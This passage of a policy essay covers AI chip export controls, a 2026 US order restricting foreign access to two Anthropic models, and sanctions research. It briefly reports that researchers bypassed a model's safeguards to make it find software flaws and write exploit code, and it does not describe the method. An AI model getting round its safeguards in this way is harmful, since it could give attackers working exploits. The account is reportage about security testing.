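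China has been in no hurry to meet its promises. It was on course to buy the soybeans in 2026 but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters (reprinted by AsiaOne) that China had learned to carry out its side of a bargain "step by step". China can still use the concessions it has not yet made as leverage if Washington becomes tougher.

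This counter-leverage has protected China only in part. Washington suspended some controls to keep minerals moving, but it kept the core restrictions of October 2022 and later added new ones. Restricting mineral exports also gives customers a reason to find other suppliers, as the ZTE ban did for China. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and to guarantee the company a minimum price. If such projects succeed, China's threat will weaken, though new refineries and magnet plants take years to build.

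### Chinese chips in 2026

Huawei leads China's effort to replace Nvidia. In September 2026 it said the training version of its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters earlier than planned. It also presented a design for linking as many as a million processors and admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

Huawei's published plans show how far its individual chips lag behind Nvidia's. In 2025 it said that its Ascend 950 chips, due in 2026, would perform about one quadrillion low-precision calculations a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about twice as many. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips, as India's engineers did with the PARAM after Washington refused them a Cray. This takes more electricity, but the larger problem is the supply of chips. In 2025 Huawei was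 reported to be planning to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chips in 2026, while Nvidia sells millions of much faster chips a year.

Memory is another bottleneck because AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, are booming, but no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei is shipping it under its own brand without naming the manufacturer. China has therefore replaced many ordinary chips but not the parts that limit how many AI processors it can build.

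### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The New York Times reported, for example, that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, at a data centre in Malaysia. The chips never entered China, so the older controls on shipments did not clearly prohibit this.

The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls said it wanted to prevent companies from using remote access to get round existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). A rule addressing the practice took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

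Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the rule controls the chips rather than their rental. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced chips to supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China. The threshold is 12 million points on a scale that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than a leading lab uses to train a model. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

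Within a week of the rule taking effect, Asian data centre operators were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. That forecast came from unnamed people familiar with the matter. Moonshot might keep some access through licences or smaller contracts.

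Its rival Z.AI had hoped to finish a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, by the end of the year. One source said the new rule could delay it into 2027 or later. But Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American labs had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The US government's chip controls therefore explain only part of the delay. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model a quarter of the planned size, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

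### Did the controls create a rival?

Critics say the controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Before 2018, Chinese companies could buy better chips from abroad and had little reason to try domestic ones. The ban on ZTE gave them a reason, and each later control sent more customers to Huawei and SMIC. A senior American official told CSIS that even before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven" in its efforts to remove American and allied technology. Chinese labs also learned to build competitive models at much lower cost, including open models that anyone can download.

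China would have built a chip industry without American pressure, though probably more slowly. It had set up a large state fund for chips in 2014, four years before the ZTE ban. The official's remark also weakens the critics' argument, because if China was already doing everything it could, the controls of October 2022 can hardly have made it try much harder. The argument that American pressure spurred China on is strongest for ZTE and Huawei.

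Supporters of the controls reply that China would be much further ahead without them. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has said his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results, because they had to use a version of Nvidia's chip weakened for export. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters at about 75 percent in May 2025 and China's at 15 percent. The controls do not account for all of the gap, since American companies also spend far more on data centres.

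Moonshot's forecast is better evidence for the supporters. Eight years after the ZTE ban, Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, still expected a model to take twice as long to build without foreign computing. If Huawei could supply enough good chips, losing rented foreign ones would not delay a model by six months or more.

Both sides can be right, because the controls reduce the computing power China has now while giving it more reason to build its own for later. So far the loss is easier to see than the gain. China no longer depends on American suppliers for some products, such as phone processors, but it still does for the computing power its best AI labs want. The United States also still leads in AI.

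### What China had

Few states could copy China's response. China could spend for years on chips that were worse than imported ones, and its home market was large enough to keep their makers in business. It already had engineers, chip factories and a government that could push companies to buy Chinese products. It had several years to prepare between the ZTE ban and the controls of 2022. It also refined most of the world's supply of materials that American factories could not replace within weeks. France and India had some of these advantages when Washington refused them computers, but neither could have stopped production at an American manufacturer such as Ford by withholding materials.

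The rule of 19 November also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because Washington fears that companies there will pass them on. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt. Malaysia earned money by hosting computing for Chinese companies, but it has no equivalent of China's rare earths to withhold. Its government prepared to warn data centres about companies on American blacklists.

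## The American order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models, June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to shut foreigners out of two of its AI models, using the same body of law as the chip controls Washington had aimed at China. American allies lost access along with everyone else. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Allied governments protested, but they probably had little to do with the reversal.

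### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

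Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. Lutnick did not explain why, according to a Bloomberg report in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

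The government could move this fast because it sent an "is-informed" letter instead of writing a general rule. Such a letter tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

The letter also covered deemed exports, in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. American law treats this as an export to that person's country. The order therefore applied to a French engineer using Fable 5 in San Francisco just as it did to one using it in Paris. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

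Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Many requests did not come from a person logging in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, another law firm's guide, points out that companies had built Anthropic's models into coding tools, sales platforms and automated agents. If an American bank's programming tool sends requests to Fable 5, Anthropic can see that the bank is a customer, but not which of the bank's programmers are American. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer and left its other models running.

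### The security concern and the dispute over motive

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if the result is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could have got from a Chinese model.

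Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that some Mythos partners were too closely linked to China, apparently with a South Korean telecom company in mind. This concern would explain a restriction on Mythos's foreign users better than the Amazon report does, but not why Fable 5 had to be withdrawn too.

Some policy experts suspected the order was retaliation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models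 are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

Others thought the government used export law because it was the easiest tool available. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that officials may have wanted to stop Fable's release to everyone, including Americans. They had no ordinary way to do that. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary safety testing and disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, as the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, points out. Export law offered a way round this, because an order cutting off foreigners would in practice shut the model down.

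This second explanation fits the evidence better. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, so officials were concerned about more than Anthropic. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may still have made them quicker to act and less willing to talk first. Under either explanation, allies lost access because of a dispute between the American government and an American company, and were not themselves the target.

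### What users fell back on

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But the model had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it. Anthropic's customers could go back to its previous model, Opus 4.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considers comparable to Fable, was still on sale everywhere. Users could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. The best were only months behind.

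A week into the shutdown, AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not significantly worse off. It expected the two sides to reach a deal soon and noted that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. The damage would grow only if the restriction lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened.

Cyber defence was the main exception. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some that run hospitals, power grids and water systems, to check their own networks. A weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker with a stronger one will find. Chatham House adds that the order shut out allied governments' AI safety institutes, which test new models for dangers. The European Commission had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, while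 it negotiated for Mythos.

Most of these substitutes were American too, and the US government could have restricted them with another letter. Only the open-weight models were safe from such an order, because nobody can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a government that relied on their developers for future models would be exchanging one foreign supplier for another.

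### Europe and the G7

European politicians reacted much more strongly than the immediate harm seemed to justify. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects many such reactions. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe's dependence was something "we have always known, but never really felt".

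Ending that dependence would be hard. According to Nolan, the European Union gets about 70 percent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, and the United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing. Europe's leading AI company, Mistral, lags behind the American labs. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed a package of laws meant to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years. It estimated the total investment needed at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay.

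The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. At the opening dinner, several delegations raised with Lutnick the idea of "trusted partners", countries or companies that would keep access to the strongest American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says the diplomats wanted the models for defence against rivals such as China. A White House official replied that Washington had an open line of communication with its allies.

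Nobody at Evian secured an exemption. The joint statement promised closer coordination on AI and asked officials to study its effects on finance and employment, while the trusted partners scheme remained under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). According to the G7 Research Group's *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), President Macron agreed that frontier models must not reach authoritarian regimes, but argued that the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

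Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, described a version of the plan that gave the United States a larger role. Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026) reports that he told reporters the United States would lead a forum of democracies on AI safety standards, which would be a "pathway" to continued access. Allies would then keep the models partly by accepting standards set under American leadership.

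### How access came back

Washington restored access in two steps, and it put American users first.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American companies and agencies |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | Approved American organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

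On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the two sides had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of the approved institutions. Four days later the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts more harmless coding work. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models so officials could test them before release. It also promised to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

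Foreign pressure is the weakest explanation for the reversal. The allies had made their case by 17 June, but the first release, nine days later, went only to American institutions. Lutnick called those institutions "trusted partners", the phrase the allies had hoped would apply to them. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. The reports from Evian describe requests for access but mention no threat to withhold anything in return.

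The company's bargaining explains the timing better. Fortune (2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns. Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. Anthropic had little to threaten the government with, and it got the restrictions lifted mainly by making concessions. It had also recently filed to sell shares to the public, and investors were unlikely to welcome a government that could switch off its best products.

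Some such deal was likely from the start because the order also hurt American interests. It took a leading product away from American businesses and barred foreign researchers at Anthropic from models they were helping to develop. AI Frontiers compared keeping the controls to telling the company to stop developing new models. This gave foreign users some protection, because Washington could not easily cut them off without hurting Americans. That protection would weaken if companies learned to check nationality reliably, since a future order could then shut out foreigners without affecting American customers.

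### GPT-5.6 and the power that remained

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June to a short list of partners that the US government had approved. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had asked for the limit. Although this was a request and not an order like the one Anthropic had received, OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen the government shut down its main competitor's best models. Users abroad who were not on the list had to wait, even though no export control applied to them.

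In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of the report.

Just after Washington lifted the controls, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* observed that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access whenever it chose. America's allies were as dependent on American models as before, and no closer to overtaking the companies that made them.

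The power was also close to arbitrary in Lovett's sense. India had known the penalties for a nuclear test in advance, but Anthropic and its foreign customers had no published rule setting out what would cause or end a shutdown. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

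Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He calls the shutdown a kneejerk response and argues that a White House trying to coerce its allies would have chosen a method less harmful to American companies. He is probably right that coercion wasn't the aim in June, but governments still learned from an accidental shutdown how quickly a deliberate one could work. Reiners still wants Washington to guarantee access, and writes that by October its controls on frontier models had only tightened since the G7 summit.

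### Pax Silica and the August letter

While the United States was restricting American AI models, it was also recruiting countries to a coalition called Pax Silica. It started the coalition in 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI models and critical minerals without relying on China. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. The agreement is not binding, but members can share in investment projects.

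The European Union joined in late June, during or just after the shutdown. France had objected at first, but Reiners reports that it gave way after informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, for example on ASML's machines. Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior digital official, asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models but did not get it. Europe had therefore protected its freedom to sell technology the United States wanted to control, but had not secured its own supply of AI.

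In July President Xi Jinping launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and promoted China's open-weight models as an alternative to American ones. The State Department then drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. In the draft, the department warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and told the signatories that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese efforts.

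Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, reported on the draft for Reuters on 14 August. The draft was undated, and he could not establish when the State Department would send it or whether officials would change it first. The department would not comment. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of critical minerals, was the only country known to have joined both groups.

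The draft threatened exclusion from Pax Silica but did not mention cutting anyone off from American models. Exclusion would be a mild penalty for a country with few investment projects at stake. But after June, a government might reasonably wonder whether a partner that had chosen China would get access to the next model like Mythos.

Washington was also trying to keep Chinese models out of the systems it helps to sell abroad. Its AI exports programme supports groups of companies that sell chips, models and applications to foreign buyers as a full package. These groups may not use open-weight models from China, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A buyer could still download Kimi or Qwen separately, but its main system would depend on American suppliers.

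China might not be a dependable alternative either. Martina reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Users could keep models they had already downloaded, but these would fall behind as newer ones appeared.

Most governments tried to avoid fully choosing a side. Southeast Asian states, which both powers were courting, have long insisted that they will not pick one. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios he thought governments were concluding that they would join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't". By October the EU and Canada were planning a partnership to strengthen their bargaining power and look for alternatives to American AI.

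## What decided whether a state got free

Foreign users of Anthropic's models regained access in 18 days, while Hungary waited 34 years for a free election. The table lists the eight cases, with separate rows where a case covers several countries or disputes. In the last column, "measure" means the stronger state lifted what it had imposed, and "dependence" means the weaker state stopped needing what the stronger one supplied.

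| Case | Withheld or threatened | Time until it hurt | Response | Cost to the weaker state | Outcome | Time until room returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia, 1948 | Soviet-bloc trade, threat of invasion | About a year | Western trade, aid and arms | Shortages, heavy military spending | Got free | 7 years (measure), less for the dependence |
| Guatemala, 1954 | Arms, then an invasion its officers expected | 9 days after the exiles crossed the border | Bought Czechoslovak arms | Its elected government, decades of repression | Failed | 32 years, until military rule ended |
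| Hungary, 1956 | Soviet toleration, then invasion | 12 days | Declared neutrality | About 3,000 dead, 150,000 refugees by the end of 1956 alone | Failed | 34 years |
| Britain, 1956 | Dollars and an IMF loan | Weeks | Left Egypt | Its war aims, $279 million of reserves in a month | Gave in | Days (measure), over a decade (dependence) |
| India, wheat, 1965 | Grain shipments | Months | Devalued, planted new wheat | Higher import prices, lost votes | Gave in on the currency, then got free | 6 years (dependence) |
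| France, 1966 | Computers for its bomb | Years, if at all | Left NATO's command | $100 million, less say in NATO | Got free | About 1 year |
| India, nuclear, 1974 | Fuel, technology, later loans | Years | Built its own reactors and bombs | Idle and underused reactors | Kept the bomb | 34 years (measure) |
| Europe, 1982 | American turbine parts | Months | Ordered companies to deliver | Limited export bans | Washington backed down | 5 months (measure) |
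| New Zealand, 1985 | Intelligence, exercises, defence guarantee | At once for its forces, barely for voters | Made its ban law | Its American alliance | Kept the ban | 25 years for renewed cooperation |
| Europe, 2018 | Dollars and the American market | Months | Blocking statute, INSTEX | At least €38 billion | Failed | Not by 2023, when INSTEX closed |
| China, 2018 | Chips and chipmaking tools | Weeks for ZTE, years for AI | Own chips, rare-earth controls | $1.4 billion for ZTE, slower chips | Partly free | 7 years for some measures, over 8 for AI chips |
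| Foreign users, 2026 | Two AI models | Hours | Used other models, asked for exemptions | Small, mostly in cyber defence | Access restored | 18 days (measure) |

Hungary regained room to act because Soviet power collapsed. In every other case in the table where the pressure eased, the stronger state was still stronger.

### Time and substitutes

Britain was far richer than Yugoslavia and had atomic bombs, but it had only weeks to find dollars, while Tito had about a year to find new trading partners. That contrast is the best support for the idea that time to adapt decides the outcome. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, found a similar pattern in disputes between 1914 and 1990. Sanctions lasted 14 months on average in the eight disputes where they worked or may have worked, and 30 months in 18 others that he thinks were settled by force. The difference may only mean that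 easy disputes end sooner.

Europe's experience over Iran is evidence that having time to prepare did not decide whether a state got free. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, so it had 22 years' warning that Washington might punish European companies for trading with a third country. In 2018 it still had no replacement for American banks and customers.

India escaped through a substitute when its new wheat ended its dependence, after years of argument with President Johnson had failed to. Guatemala also found a substitute, another arms supplier, but one shipload could not save the government.

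Other studies also suggest that substitutes matter, though not in every case. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Europe largely stopped buying Russian crude oil. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, cite research showing that China and India took about 75 percent of Russia's crude exports in early 2023, up from 26 percent in 2021. But Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, found that outside help defeated sanctions only when the target had originally depended on the sanctioning state for imports, as Yugoslavia had.

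Substitute partners ought to be easier to find than they were in 1948. Duck of Minerva's *Today's sanctions aren't special. They're just keeping up* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of possible pairs of countries traded in 1950 and roughly 82 percent did in 2023. But a hegemon can also threaten the new partner. Felbermayr and colleagues describe research which found that American pressure on other countries' trade with Cuba hurt Cubans considerably more than America's own sanctions did directly.

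Open markets can also add to the harm sanctions do. Morrow and Carriere tested the common claim that globalisation blunts sanctions and found that the reverse was partly true for India and Pakistan in 1998, because investors who expected sanctions to hurt sent less money.

### Counter-leverage, restraint and distance

China is the clearest case of a weaker state getting relief by withholding something the stronger one needed. New Zealand held out without such leverage, since the US Navy could easily manage without its ports. Few states could do what China did. Felbermayr and colleagues conclude that sanctions usually do only slight and brief harm to the state that imposes them. That state normally has the larger economy, and it chooses what to withhold and when.

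France's success in 1966 owed a good deal to American restraint, since President Johnson overruled advisers who wanted a harsher response. Opposition inside the United States also helped in some cases, as when farmers and exporters undermined the 1998 sanctions on India.

But domestic politics can also make a hegemon less restrained. In 1980 the House of Representatives voted to block reactor fuel that President Carter wanted to send to India. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in *Understanding and improving sanctions today*, argue that sanctions let legislators show they are doing something while bearing little responsibility for the result. They point to organised pressure inside the United States to keep the 1962 embargo on Cuba.

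The stronger state's restraint also protects a weaker state less than the other routes do, because a different American president could have treated France or New Zealand much worse.

Distance from the stronger state's army helps explain why Yugoslavia survived and Hungary, which had a Soviet garrison, did not. But France had thousands of American soldiers on its territory in 1966, and they left when de Gaulle told them to. A nearby army is dangerous only if its government might use it, so the effect of distance is hard to separate from the effect of the stronger state's restraint. Distance also doesn't explain why Britain gave in to a country that never threatened to fight it.

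### How often sanctions achieve their aims

Sanctions are only one kind of leverage, but researchers have counted them more thoroughly than any other. The best-known count is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. Its second edition (1990) covered 115 episodes since 1914, classed 40 as successes and gave an overall success rate of 34 percent.

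Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each episode from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. An episode could therefore count as a success if the result was "somewhat successful" and sanctions made a "modest contribution" to it.

Pape accepted only five of the 40 as successes. He required that the target concede a significant part of the demand, that the sanctions or the threat of them come first, and that no other explanation be more credible. By his count, military force or a foreign-backed coup settled 18 of the disputes, and in eight the target made no meaningful concession. Six were commercial quarrels that he thought did not belong in the study, and the evidence on three was too mixed to decide. Five successes out of 115 is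 about 4 percent, or 6 percent if the total leaves out 30 entries that Pape considered duplicates or not true sanctions.

So the gap comes mainly from how much credit sanctions get when force was also used or threatened. Suez is one disputed case. Pape thinks Britain and France retreated because of the Soviet nuclear threat, which may be right about the ceasefire. But his own method is to ask which threat came shortly before the concession. That suggests financial pressure led to the withdrawal, because Britain announced it four weeks after the Soviet notes and just before it had to publish its falling reserves.

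Pape also doesn't count the American pressure on India in 1965 as a success, because India had already chosen the farm policy that Johnson wanted. That is largely true, but India also devalued the rupee under pressure. Pape might reply that devaluation was an economic demand and so outside his subject. Counting both cases would raise his successes from five to seven, still far below Hufbauer's 40.

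Pape found no statistically significant link between how much output a target lost to sanctions and its willingness to concede. He reports that sanctions cut Iraq's output by 48 percent for more than five years without making it yield. Hufbauer and his colleagues put the loss to Britain and France, which did withdraw from Suez, at 0.3 percent.

The Global Sanctions Database is newer and much larger, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues sort its outcomes by aim. Of the 455 cases meant to defend human rights, about 40 percent ended in full or partial success, 5 percent in a negotiated settlement and 15 percent in failure. The remaining cases, roughly 40 percent, were still in force. Sanctions meant to destabilise a government failed more often than they succeeded.

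Sabatini and Isard used the same database to examine 858 sanctions aimed at human rights, democracy or regime change. They counted 436 successes, 113 failures and 309 cases still running. The success rate was 79 percent among finished cases and 51 percent among all cases.

These rates are much higher than Pape's largely because the database relies on what the sanctioning governments announced. Governments have an obvious reason to call their own policies successful, and they can avoid admitting failure by leaving sanctions in place, as the United States has with Cuba. The database also leaves out Pape's test of whether sanctions were the reason a government got what it wanted. His count is therefore better evidence of what sanctions can do alone, though it is probably too strict for cases like Suez in which several pressures worked together.

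Some researchers expect allies to give in more readily than enemies. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues that allies expect fewer future conflicts and so worry less that a concession will weaken them later. Britain in 1956 fits this argument, but France, New Zealand and the Europeans in 1982 do not.

### Threats that leave no record

Well-known cases are a poor sample of all cases. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, point out that early researchers mostly studied prominent sanctions, which had become prominent because they went on for years without success. For the weaker states, these were the famous escapes and refusals to give in. The eight cases here have a similar slant. Guatemala and Hungary only partly correct it, because they are famous too, and the eight cases leave out governments that never tried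 to resist.

Successful threats also tend to be missing from the record. A government that would give in to sanctions does better to give in before they start and avoid the damage. Sanctions therefore fall mostly on governments willing to endure them, and a researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will underestimate the stronger state's leverage.

In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) tested this on 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where official procedures make threats easy to trace. In 69 percent of them, the United States threatened sanctions but never imposed them. It won significant concessions in 66.7 percent of those disputes, compared with 41.7 percent of the disputes in which it imposed sanctions. Only five episodes in Hufbauer's data ended with a threat, and four of those were complete successes.

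Disputes over fishing nets or import rules may not be a good guide to disputes over bombs and alliances. Drezner argues that the bargaining works the same way, but this is hard to check because governments usually keep security threats secret. His argument gets some support from a broader dataset by Morgan and colleagues, which includes security disputes. It covers 1,412 cases, and 40 percent of them never went beyond threats. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, earlier work with this dataset found that targets changed their policies in more than half of the cases once threats were included.

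Even that dataset leaves out threats that nobody needs to make. Suppose 100 governments each want to do something a hegemon dislikes, and each knows that the hegemon would punish it. Forty want it enough to accept the punishment. The other 60 do not, but they give way at different points:

- 30 drop the plan without hearing a word from the hegemon.
- 20 drop it after an open threat.
- 10 think the hegemon is bluffing, go ahead, and give in once sanctions begin.

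| What a researcher counts | Episodes | Times the hegemon got its way | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions imposed | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Sanctions and open threats | 70 | 30 | 43% |
| All governments that wanted to act | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The hegemon's power is the same in every row. If the ten doubters had believed the threat, the hegemon would have sanctioned 40 governments without changing any of their minds. The success rate of its sanctions would have been zero, although 60 of the 100 governments would still have done what it wanted.

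A rise in sanctions may mean that leverage has weakened. Felbermayr and colleagues find that before the 1970s large states were slightly less likely to sanction much smaller states than states their own size, but since the 1990s they have been more likely to. They suspect that threats alone used to be enough to make small states comply, and that small states now ignore more threats because they can trade elsewhere.

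Nobody can count the governments that give in silently. Morgan and colleagues leave out standing threats, such as the American warning to any country that might test a nuclear weapon, because including them would count every country that never wanted a bomb as a success for American pressure.

Records of threats also miss some successes by weaker states because, as Drezner notes, a government may never make a threat that it expects to fail. The United States held back on New Zealand's trade partly because Shultz expected harsher treatment to backfire. Hidden concessions are probably more common than these unrecorded successes, given how often recorded threats succeed, but no dataset can establish the proportion.

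### What the cases can and cannot separate

The best-supported explanation is that states got free when they could obtain a substitute for what the stronger state supplied and had time to bring it in. No state in the table held out by its own efforts when the harm was both quick and severe. Britain gave in, Hungary and Guatemala lost their governments, and European companies left Iran. Yugoslavia ended its dependence on Soviet trade, and India ended its dependence on American wheat. Each had a substitute it could obtain and at least several months to bring it in.

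Having a substitute probably matters more than having time to prepare. Europe had decades to prepare for American financial pressure but no alternative to the dollar, and it failed to escape that pressure. Foreign users had almost no warning of the 2026 shutdown, but other AI models were available, and most users lost little. The 2026 case is weak evidence because the shutdown was so short.

The cases don't show how much counter-leverage mattered and how much restraint did. Shultz spared New Zealand's exports partly because he was worried about Australia, and Reagan's officials wanted to end the pipeline sanctions partly because American companies were losing sales. In both disputes, Washington showed restraint but was also protecting things it needed.

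They also show little about how much each government wanted what it was defending. Felbermayr and colleagues stress that the cost of sanctions matters only relative to what the target has at stake. India gave way on its exchange rate when it needed wheat and aid, but it would not give up its bomb for reactor fuel or loans. In the nuclear dispute it had more time, had more alternatives and cared more about what it was defending, so the comparison cannot show which of these explains the different outcome.

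## Whether reversibility is what made the existing order bearable

Most states that depended on the United States after 1945 never tried to break free, and they seldom showed much wish to. They traded in dollars and relied on American forces for protection. One explanation is that they tolerated American power because they knew they could end their dependence on it, or that other states might one day overtake the United States. Reversibility here means that a state can end its dependence or that the ranking of powers can change, not that Washington can lift its own sanctions.

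Here, an order is bearable for a weaker state if its people can reasonably put up with it rather than take large risks to escape. This is a lower standard than non-domination, because people can reasonably accept some domination in return for food or safety.

### The argument in four steps

1. Weaker states could end their dependence on the hegemon at a cost they could survive, or could expect the ranking of powers to change.
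2. A hegemon that others can leave has to restrain itself in order to keep them.
3. This restraint, together with the knowledge that they could leave, let weaker states live with the hegemon's power.
4. Nothing else in the order would have made that power bearable if leaving had been impossible.

Steps 1 to 3 would show only that the chance of leaving helped. The argument also needs step 4 to show that this chance is what made the order bearable.

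Some weaker states could end a dependence on a stronger one, as Yugoslavia and India did, but European companies could not give up the dollar. Weaker states would usually have been wrong to expect the ranking of powers to change. Of the dominant states in the eight cases, only the Soviet Union lost its position, and Hungarians in 1957 had no good reason to expect that it would.

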